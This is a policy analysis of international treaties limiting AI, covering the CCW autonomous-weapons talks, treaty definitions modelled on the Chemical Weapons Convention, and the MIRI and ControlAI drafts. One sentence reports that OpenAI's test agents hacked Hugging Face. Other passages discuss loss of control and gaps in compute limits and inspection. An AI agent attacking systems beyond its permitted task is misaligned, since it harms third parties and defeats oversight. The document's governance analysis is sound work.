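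*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night, though parts of it rest on reports from a closed meeting. Supporters of a treaty first offered a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen was a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", even though the CCW's full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

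Løvold says Russia refused the word "negotiate", while Jurist attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The official final document names no objectors, according to 日本時事新聞. Both accounts could be right, since the outcome left open the possibility of the non-binding document that the United States wanted.

The decision still goes further than the old mandate, under which the expert group had to formulate elements of an instrument. The group now has to write the instrument itself. It will begin on 1 March 2027 and report in 2028, when it will recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The recommendation will need consensus too, so Russia and the United States can each block it. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of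 a clear mandate to negotiate.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. They would no longer need Russian or American consent, but the treaty wouldn't bind either country unless that country joined.

### What the United States and China have put in writing

In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping addressed part of the subject directly, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The affirmation is a political statement rather than a treaty, and it does not define control or provide any way to check it.

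President Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In December, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted that, according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That is broader than Bessent's version and doesn't single out military decisions.

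Even the nuclear statement leaves a difficult case open. Suppose an AI warning system reports incoming missiles and recommends a launch, and the president has six minutes to respond. The president makes the decision, but on evidence that only a machine has had time to examine. Being "involved" could mean even less, since an officer who signs a list of 500 targets compiled by software is involved even if nobody has read the list.

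### A setting that inspectors cannot see

The September definition weakens the argument that AI is too vague for a treaty. Governments with views as different as Austria's and Russia's accepted a description of what a system does, without having to agree on what counts as intelligence. But accepting it required little of them. Türkiye said that the text created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding agreement. Governments would probably fight much harder over "specific group of targets" if the phrase determined which drones they had to scrap.

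Enforcing a ban would be harder still. Suppose a drone finds a tank and sends a picture to an operator, who must approve the strike. Changing one software setting could remove that step without changing the airframe, camera or explosive. The capability wording covers the drone if the automatic mode is installed, but an army could delete the mode before an inspection and reinstall it the next day.

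Inspectors would therefore need to read the software and confirm that the drone runs the same version in combat. Türkiye has stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. The CCW also has no inspectorate, and in November its members agreed to add one full-time post to its support unit.

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which had 111 members in May 2026, is often cited as a ban that came before armies used the weapon. It applies to lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. An expert can learn a good deal about what a laser was designed to do from its power and optics, but an autonomous drone may have no physical feature that helps show whether a ban would cover it.

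Hardware can still help enforce some of the restrictions. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres per hour on a 30-minute battery can't travel more than 30 kilometres, whatever its software allows. Investigators can also use evidence from an attack to work out how much checking took place, but only after the attack has happened. If one operator needs 20 seconds to examine each target and 200 drones hit 200 vehicles in ten minutes, the operator can have examined only 30 of them during the attack, and investigators could ask who chose the other 170.

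## Looking for a property that could do toxicity's work

The Chemical Weapons Convention bases its definition on toxicity, so it covered even poisons that no chemist had made yet. If AI had a comparable property, a treaty could cover dangerous systems before anybody built them. According to the Hoover Institution, governments could identify chemical agents and ban them, but AI would be harder to ban because it is a collection of technologies with both civilian and military uses.

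People disagree even about the narrower term "AI weapon". In the comments on *Lessons for AI governance from the Biological Weapons Convention*, a forum post, one participant thinks the term is too hard to define for a complete ban. Another replies that software built to find and destroy targets should be about as easy to separate from civilian AI as biological weapons are from ordinary biology, but concedes that most people don't regard developing general AI as weapons work.

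### Who has borrowed from the convention

The convention's full formula has a broad property, an exception for permitted purposes, and a condition on type and quantity. No published proposal appears to apply all of it to AI, though several borrow parts. Al Ramiah and colleagues use the convention and its agency as a model for inspecting infrastructure that has both peaceful and dangerous uses, but they propose limiting compute. Miotti also drew on the convention's principles for a draft treaty with a compute cap. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) borrows the protection for peaceful uses, arguing that a ban on autonomous weapons could leave civilian uses of autonomous technology alone, as the convention does with the chemical industry.

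The closest attempt is a definition of AI "weaponization" that two Berkeley researchers, Gupta and Reddie (2026), propose in *The LLM Mirage*. An AI system meets the definition if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. The definition doesn't depend on compute, because small models can be effective weapons. According to the paper, Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading Nvidia chip. The definition is also meant to exclude harmless work, such as a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets.

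The convention allows toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, but Gupta and Reddie's definition covers a dangerous capability whatever the developer intended. A program that finds unknown flaws in software and writes code to exploit them would count as weaponised even if its owner used it only to repair clients' systems. They designed the definition to guide export controls and disclosure rules, where an overly broad definition does less damage than it would in a ban.

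### Five candidates

The table shows how five properties rate against the six tests drawn from the convention, with toxicity for comparison. The ratings are judgements, explained below.

| Property | Breadth | Link to harm | Measurability | Timing | Room for ordinary work | Ease of updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of training | Partial | Poor | Good | Good | Partial | Partial |
| General capability | Partial | Partial | Partial | Poor | Poor | Partial |
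| Autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Partial | Good | Poor | Poor | Partial | Partial |
| Power to defeat human authorities | Partial | Good | Poor | Poor | Good | Good |
| Absence of human control | Partial | Partial | Poor | Partial | Good | Good |
| Toxicity | Good | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Good |

Training compute is the only AI property in the table that inspectors could establish from chips and records before a system exists. It fails on the link to harm because a developer with a better method can build an equally dangerous model with less compute. It is still relevant, since using more compute with the same method produces a stronger model. Officials could easily change the threshold, but they would have to keep changing it as methods improved.

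General capability means skill at a wide range of tasks, whatever the system's design. A ban based on it would miss a model that was expert only in virology and cover much of what customers now pay for. Testers can also measure it only in a trained model, and they have to replace their tests as models reach very high scores.

Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence comes closer to what people fear about loss of control. A system that lacks any one of the three is much less likely to escape its owners. But autonomy is hard to measure because it depends heavily on software outside the model. A ban based on this combination would also permit the narrow virology model.

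The British bill defines superintelligence by its power to defeat human authorities. The operative text of Scher and colleagues' treaty similarly covers AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Such definitions are tied directly to harm, exclude ordinary products, and contain no numbers that would need updating. But nobody knows how to establish safely that a system has this power, and a model that helped a small group release a virus might not have it.

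Campaigners against autonomous weapons usually choose the absence of human control as the defining property. Human Rights Watch cites the treaty on anti-personnel mines as a precedent. The treaty bans a mine that goes off when someone steps near it, but not one that a soldier watches and detonates by remote control, even though both might contain the same explosive. *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, from the German peace research institute IFSH, summarises an argument by Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer that governments cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category and should require human control of targeting instead.

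Control is a relation between people and a system, so the same weights could be under control in one building and out of control in another. Governments can demand evidence of control before deployment, though not before training. A ban on uncontrolled systems would also not stop a terrorist who fully controlled a model from using it to plan an attack.

In the table, the AI property that is easiest to measure has the weakest link to harm, and the two with the strongest links are among the hardest to measure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in choosing when to relax a limit on AI, because a condition that accurately reflects the danger is generally harder to verify.

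Toxicity largely avoids this trade-off because chemists can test samples. A laboratory can identify a nerve agent from an amount far too small to poison a city, and the result holds for the rest of the tank. Nobody can take a harmless sample of a superintelligence. An AI system's abilities may also change a great deal if its owner connects it to the internet, whereas a nerve agent stays just as toxic if its owner moves it to a different tank.

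### A clause modelled on Article II

On its own, toxicity leaves little room for ordinary work, and the convention relies on its exceptions for purpose to provide it. An imperfect AI property might therefore still be useful if the rest of the formula made up for its faults. A clause in the same form as Article II could read:

1. No state shall develop, acquire, keep, transfer or run a prohibited AI system, or help anyone else to do so.
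2. A hazardous AI system is any AI system whose outputs or actions can cause mass casualties or end human control of a state, or can substantially help people to do either, whatever its design or method of training.
3. A hazardous AI system is prohibited unless its holder intends it only for permitted purposes, and its type and quantity are consistent with those purposes.
4. Permitted purposes are medicine, research, industry, education and other peaceful purposes; protection against hazardous AI systems; and military purposes that do not depend on the effects in paragraph 2.
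5. Quantity means training compute, the number of copies running at once, and their combined speed.

Paragraph 2 lists help with mass killing alongside the power to defeat authorities so that the clause also covers narrow models. Paragraph 4 omits the separate exception for law enforcement that caused disputes over tear gas and sedatives under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A police force could still use AI for paperwork, which would count as a peaceful purpose.

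### Compute, copies and speed

The OPCW calls the condition on type and quantity the "principle of consistency". A chemical inspector applies it by weighing a stockpile. Section 4 of ControlAI's draft is loosely similar, since it covers resources "measurable by reference to quantity, capacity or throughput". But the quantities there are of inputs to AI development, above all compute, and the section does not compare the amount of AI somebody holds with what they want it for.

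An AI treaty could measure quantity by training compute, which is fixed once training ends. Training compute roughly indicates how capable each copy of a model is, so it is more like a poison's toxicity than the amount of it.

Counting copies of a model seems closer to counting tonnes of sarin, but a factory has to manufacture each tonne, while anyone with the weights can copy them in minutes. Copies in storage do nothing, so it makes more sense to count only those that are running. Even that count can mislead, because 100 copies that each write 500 tokens per second do roughly as much work as 1,000 copies that each write 50.

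Combined running speed treats those two cases alike. For a model of DeepSeek-R1's size, both need about 37 H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed. Inspectors can count chips more easily than copies. A drafter would probably want to measure strength by training compute and amount by combined running speed.

### A drug-design model and a general agent

Suppose a pharmaceutical company has a model with seven billion parameters that proposes new molecules. Gupta and Reddie point to research in which AI built for drug discovery generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of which were not on any regulatory watchlist. The company's model could do the same, so assume it is hazardous under paragraph 2. Its purpose is medical, and its type fits that purpose because it can only propose molecules. The clause therefore allows it, which is surely the right result.

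If an employee starts using the model to design nerve agents, the model becomes a prohibited system, much as the stolen chlorine became a weapon. The chemical and biological weapons conventions already cover the poison itself. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* explains that those conventions depend on purpose, so they apply whether or not somebody used AI to develop the weapon. The new clause would also prohibit the model.

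The condition on quantity doesn't help here. A large stockpile of sarin is evidence of a bad purpose, but an honest user of the drug-design model needs far more computation than a poisoner. If the model writes each molecule as 100 tokens, a molecule takes about 1.4×10^12 FLOP. Eight H100s at a tenth of their peak speed could propose about 50 million molecules per day, and a company searching for a medicine might well want that many. A poisoner needs only one that works, and a single chip at that speed would produce more than 4,000 candidates in a minute.

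Now suppose a software company sells a general agent that writes programs, answers customers and manages accounts. The agent can also break into the control systems of power stations, so paragraph 2 covers it. The company's purpose is industrial and therefore permitted. The agent's type is consistent with that purpose, as it would be with almost any other, so this part of the test excludes almost nothing.

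Quantity doesn't exclude much either. A waterworks needs a predictable amount of chlorine, but nobody can calculate how much office work the world needs. If the company runs 20,000 copies this year and 200,000 next year, its managers can say that customers found more work for the copies. Negotiators could set a maximum number of copies, but that would be an ordinary technical limit, chosen without reference to the purpose.

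### When the maker means well

A purpose test separates weapons from products only if the danger depends on what people intend. This is broadly true of chemical weapons. Chemicals also cause accidents, but the convention leaves those to safety law. In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The gas was not a chemical weapon, because the plant's owners intended it for making pesticide.

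An AI treaty could not leave accidents to safety law if a single accident might do irreversible harm worldwide. Under the clause above, a company could build a general system far more capable than its staff, intend it only for medicine, and lose control of it without breaking the ban. The condition on type and quantity would not prevent this, because curing diseases could justify a very capable system and an enormous number of copies.

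Something like this happened on a small scale when OpenAI's test agents hacked Hugging Face. Research is a permitted purpose, and a thousand or so agents is not an obviously excessive number for an AI company's test. The clause would probably have allowed the system until the attack, and perhaps afterwards, because the company's purpose had not changed.

For this reason, other drafters have avoided making a ban depend on purpose. ControlAI's draft allows no defence of good intentions and also punishes recklessness. Scher and colleagues point out that the protocol on blinding lasers covers weapons "specifically designed" to blind people, which does not stop anyone from making such a weapon by accident. Their own treaty therefore also forbids activities that materially advance towards superintelligence.

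Purpose would be a difficult test even for misuse, because governments disagree about which purposes are bad. In *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, Lin contrasts germ weapons, whose use almost everyone condemns, with programs that break into computers. Most countries spy on others but object to being spied on, so each considers its own use of the same program beneficial. Governments would likewise disagree about which uses of AI a treaty banning "hostile" purposes covered.

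Inspectors also could not easily check a government's stated purpose. In *A Cyber Warfare Convention?*, Brown and Friedman consider what lessons the chemical and biological weapons conventions offer for a treaty on cyber weapons. They note that the ban on biological weapons allows research on defences, which is hard to tell from research on attack, and that efforts to create an inspection system for the ban have failed. A cyber warfare base would be even harder to recognise, because it could look much like a college dormitory.

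A drafter could fix the clause by requiring the holder of a hazardous system to show that people can reliably stop it. A system that nobody could control would then be illegal whatever its maker intended. But legality would depend mainly on evidence of human control, which inspectors can't yet measure well, and a government that trusted its own engineers would be tempted to accept weak evidence.

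### Treaties without a common property

A ban on AI may not need a property like toxicity. Laura Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues that a prohibition does not need a clearly defined class of weapons. Past treaties have defined what they ban by physical description, function, effect or use. In the talks on autonomous weapons, India has argued that states must define the weapons first, because they cannot otherwise know what they are regulating. Pakistan and Palestine disagree, partly because autonomy is a capability that armies can add to existing weapons.

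The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how well technical limits can work without a general definition of a dangerous ship, and how people get round them. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and similar vessels in five navies. Warships of up to 10,000 tons, with guns of up to eight inches, did not count towards the cap, so all five navies built cruisers at or near that size. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit cruisers in 1930. The exemption was tolerable because no designer could fit a battleship's guns and armour into a 10,000-ton hull.

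AI developers can do something very similar, because algorithmic progress lets them fit more capability under a fixed compute limit every year. Finke therefore assumes that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development by itself.

A treaty can also use a list. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher mentions the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, as an interesting precedent. The original protocol limited the production and consumption of eight listed chemicals, five CFCs and three halons. Its drafters had a common property, the amount of ozone that a tonne of each chemical destroys, but they used it only to weigh the listed chemicals against one another. One tonne of the most damaging halon, for example, counts as ten tonnes of a standard CFC. A chemical that was not on the list stayed legal however much ozone it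 destroyed.

Carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that does slightly more damage per tonne than the standard CFC, was not on the Montreal Protocol's list until governments amended the protocol in 1990. They can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a vote that binds every member, but adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The delay did limited harm, because the ozone layer thins over years and a tonne of CFC destroys no more ozone today than it did in 1987. But an entry on a list of AI techniques or models could be out of date within months.

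Bruun also warns against reading too much into the success of past weapons bans. Outright bans under the convention that hosts the autonomous weapons talks mainly cover weapons that armies had shown no interest in using. Armies have clearly shown interest in using advanced AI.

An AI treaty that relied on lists and limits would lack the protection that the general purpose criterion gave against Novichok agents before they were on any schedule. A dangerous new method that used little compute and appeared on no list would be legal until the treaty's members acted. But a limit on training compute applies equally to a well-meaning company and a hostile army, so it can prevent accidents that a purpose test would allow.

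## Combining several objects in one prohibition

A treaty can combine a broad aim that inspectors can't measure with a measurable limit that misses some dangerous systems. The British bill and the MIRI draft both use several objects, so that one rule can apply where another fails.

### Four kinds of rule in the British bill

The text that ControlAI published before the bill was introduced would ban superintelligence as an end product, require monitoring of resources, restrict skills and ban "precursor accelerants" such as automated AI research. Under section 4, a resource must be measurable, it must be an essential input to work that materially contributes to superintelligence, and the home secretary must have listed it. The home secretary has to list compute, defined as the capacity of chips designed or set up mainly for AI.

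The bill sets no limit on compute. Under section 12, designated suppliers would send the government regular returns showing their total capacity and each large customer's share. Suppose the government sets the reporting level at 10% of a supplier's capacity. A company that rents 20,000 of one supplier's 50,000 chips would appear in the next return, and officials could ask what it was training. If the company instead rented 4,500 chips from each of five suppliers of that size, it would have 22,500 chips and appear in no return. The suppliers' registers would list it, but officials would have to request all five and add up the figures.

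A developer with an efficient method might need too little compute to attract attention. The rules on skills would still require it to filter its training data and avoid rewarding its model for hacking. If it didn't train its model to hack but used AI agents to improve AI, the ban on automated research would apply. Only the ban on superintelligence would cover a new method that used little compute, improved none of the listed skills and involved no automated research. Such a case would be hard to prosecute because the bill presumes a substantial risk only when a listed skill has improved.

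### How the parts of the MIRI draft depend on one another

Scher and colleagues' draft bans developing or deploying superintelligence outright, then adds rules that inspectors can check. These include a compute limit, which inspectors can enforce only if they know where the chips are, so the draft also requires chips to be consolidated and tracked. It restricts research as well, because better methods would otherwise make small, unmonitored clusters dangerous.

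Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI draft would require chips to be gathered into monitored sites. They also point out that tracking new chips makes hidden ones easier to find. If no new chips can be diverted, inspectors need to find the hidden ones only once, when the treaty starts.

Hardware rules matter even if everyone obeys the training limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which two powers stop advancing their AI but keep adding computing capacity. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years later it would need 5.74 months, although the capability gap is the same. The MIRI draft would let its governing council cap annual chip production so that a country that abandoned the treaty could not use stockpiled chips to race ahead.

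The safeguards in an AI ban are not independent, so combining them could catch fewer violations than if they were. Two independent safeguards that each miss one violation in five would both miss only one in 25. But Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and marks which ones cause or worsen others. If a state refuses international inspection, for instance, it becomes harder to track its old chips, track its new ones and trust the monitoring equipment, and the research restrictions may fail as well. One refusal could therefore disable most of the treaty, and the share of missed violations could be much closer to one in five.

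### Exceptions for narrow applications

The MIRI draft has separate exceptions for research and for training. A laboratory whose narrow research is legal under Article VIII still has to ask for an exemption under Article IV before a training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the technical body can presume approval for kinds of work it considers safe.

ControlAI's draft has no exception for narrow systems. The burden of its precautions must be proportionate to the risk, and the government must explain to Parliament why those precautions restrict no more than the threat requires.

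An exception based only on purpose would be easy to abuse, since a company could call a general model "medical" because it hopes to sell it to hospitals. Basing the exception on things inspectors can see would be safer. A treaty might exempt models that learn only from protein sequences and produce only protein sequences, up to 10^25 FLOP, and require a new approval before anyone trains them on text. Inspectors could check this because the MIRI draft already gives them supervised access to the code and data for runs above 10^22 FLOP. The exception should not cover training on data about dangerous viruses and toxins, since a narrow model can still help someone make a weapon.

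### Five cases

The table applies six rules to five invented cases. The first four rules come from the two drafts, with some simplification, and the last two are illustrative:

- **Compute:** the MIRI draft's requirement for approval above 10^22 FLOP and its ban above 10^24.
- **Technique:** the MIRI draft's list of approved training methods, plus the British ban on automated AI research.
- **Capability:** a ban on systems with the skills listed in section 5 of ControlAI's draft.
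- **Superintelligence:** the MIRI draft's ban, which assumes that any unauthorised training over its limits is aimed at superintelligence.
- **Finished model:** a ban on keeping or releasing a model that breaks the compute or capability rule, unless it is older than the treaty.
- **Use:** a ban on unauthorised cyberattacks, on making weapons of mass destruction, and on weapons that select people as targets without a human decision.

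| Does the rule forbid it? | Compute | Technique | Capability | Superintelligence | Finished model | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General training run of 3×10^25 FLOP | Yes | Not if it uses approved methods | Unknown before testing | Yes, by assumption | Yes | Not until someone misuses the model |
| General model of 5×10^23 FLOP, expert at hacking | Not with approval | Not if it uses approved methods | Yes, if it can hack independently | Not with approval | Yes, once a test reveals the skill | Only when it attacks |
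| 5,000 copies of an existing model working together | No | Only if they do AI research | Perhaps, if inspectors test the group | Perhaps | No | Only when they attack |
| Protein model of 2×10^24 FLOP | Yes, unless exempt | No | Probably not | Yes, by assumption, unless exempt | Yes, unless exempt | Only if someone makes a weapon |
| Tiny model that picks targets in a weapon | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the targets are people |

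The largest run gets a "yes" under superintelligence only because it exceeds the compute limit, and nobody has shown that the model would be superintelligent. If negotiators raised the limit to 10^27 FLOP, the assumption would no longer apply, and both answers would change to "no".

The hacking model falls below the threshold for the training ban, but its developer would need approval, and inspectors could pause the run if they noticed the model's hacking ability. A group that didn't seek approval could train the model in about a year on 16 unmonitored H100s.

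The compute rule doesn't cover the 5,000 copies because running them involves no training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds the same gap in existing law, where compute thresholds trigger no duties for inference. Counting inference toward the limit wouldn't help much. If the copies are the size of DeepSeek-R1 and each writes 50 tokens per second, they need about 185 H100s and use roughly 6×10^23 FLOP in a year, so they could run for more than a year and a half before reaching the 10^24 limit. The cluster would have to be in a monitored site, but the inspectors there would see only permitted inference. The software that coordinates the copies wouldn't need approval either, because the MIRI draft's definition of AI methods excludes methods that leave a model's weights unchanged.

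Testing only one copy of a model could badly mislead inspectors. Suppose a copy breaks into a certain kind of network once in 2,000 attempts. In a test of 300 attempts, it would have an 86% chance of failing every time and therefore looking safe. If 5,000 copies each tried once, independently, there would be a 92% chance that at least one got in. Inspectors should therefore test groups of copies as well as single ones. Monitoring the copies' actions would also help, but Ansari rated 20 ways of governing inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

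Two parts of the MIRI draft conflict over the protein model, since one encourages the research and the other forbids the training run unless it has an exemption. Section 5 covers the ability to design biological weapons, but only if the system can do so independently. A model that proposes proteins when a scientist asks for them probably isn't covered, even if some of the proteins are very dangerous.

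Training the targeting model might take 10^17 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in under two minutes. A compute limit low enough to cover it would be absurd. Section 5 doesn't cover it either, because it lists the ability to design, make, modify or obtain weapons but not the ability to aim them. Only the use ban applies, so governments that want to prohibit such weapons need a separate rule or treaty. Scher and colleagues expect even the matters in their own draft to be split across several agreements in practice.

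### What to decide first

Drafters should start with the harm they want to prevent. Finke notes that governments would have to agree on why they are limiting AI, as well as on the goal of limiting it, before they could tell when to relax the limits. The reasons Finke lists include loss of control, catastrophic misuse, military AI that upsets deterrence, and unemployment. A treaty about loss of control would focus on large general training runs and automated AI research. A treaty about misuse would also need rules for small models that can provide detailed information about viruses, and one about deterrence would have to cover military sites. Limiting training would do little about unemployment, because companies could still replace staff with existing models.

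Governments that sign the same limit for different reasons will later disagree about whether to relax it. For example, the United States might sign because it fears loss of control, and China because it fears unemployment. If researchers then found a reliable way to control advanced AI, the United States would want to raise the limit, but China would have no reason to. Finke suggests keeping the restrictions for five years while a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing them. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the restrictions for two more years or end them. A compute limit needs such conditions because compute is only a proxy for danger. Finke thinks a limit on capabilities might not need them if it tracked the risk accurately, though nobody yet knows how to specify one that developers couldn't game.

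Once it is settled what harm the ban should prevent, the drafter can write the broad aim, which has to cover all of that harm. "Prevent superintelligence" is too narrow for governments that also fear engineered pandemics, because a model that can design viruses might be poor at everything else.

The drafter sets the measurable limits next. At least one should apply before training starts, and another should cover what people do with finished models. The drafter also has to check that inspectors could find a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as a compute limit falls, searching for hidden chips will become unworkable before monitoring declared sites does. Exceptions should be written after the limits are fixed, because it isn't clear until then who needs one. The drafter can find out with little effort by testing the text against invented cases, as above.

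The last decision is who can change the limits and who can block a change. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. The council's first members are the United States and China, and either can block approval. The draft doesn't say whether the head could reissue a change after it lapses. Under ControlAI's draft, the home secretary could add another resource to the list unless Parliament objected, but would need Parliament's approval to add a skill or an accelerant.

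Governments might adopt the rules in a different order from the one in the draft. MIRI suggests that the United States and China start with a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each begins tracking its own chips. They would then give advance notice of major training runs and later accept binding limits. A use ban is the easiest of these to sign, but it does the least to stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

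### Gaps, double coverage and frozen annexes

Gaps can open between rules that each work as intended, as with the 5,000 copies. An early sign of such a gap would be that declared training stays level for a year while the systems people run get much better at dangerous tasks. The improvement must then come from undeclared training or from something the treaty doesn't count, such as inference. Other gaps are drafting errors. Section 20 of ControlAI's draft sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection is about government reviews, and the offence of ignoring the compulsory precautions is in section 13(9). A company that ignored the precautions could argue that the fine doesn't apply.

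Double coverage wastes the time of people doing harmless work. Under the MIRI draft, the protein laboratory might need an exemption, a check of its methods, and written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If the British rules also applied, it would have to take precautions against improving the listed skills. Officials can recognize the problem by a long queue of requests, nearly all of which succeed. If they take months to review 100 protein models and approve 97, they could presume approval for models of that kind and spend their time on the few doubtful ones.

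A veto can block updates to an annex while the technology advances. The MIRI draft schedules a review conference every three years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls 216-fold between conferences, so a limit that nobody can lower in the meantime soon becomes far too high. The first sign of this problem would be an emergency change that lapses after 30 days because one council member refused to extend it.

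In the meantime, the MIRI draft's Article I would be a weaker backstop than the Chemical Weapons Convention's general definition. It forbids activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, but only "as described in this Agreement", so an inspector would still have to apply the limits that the veto has kept from changing.
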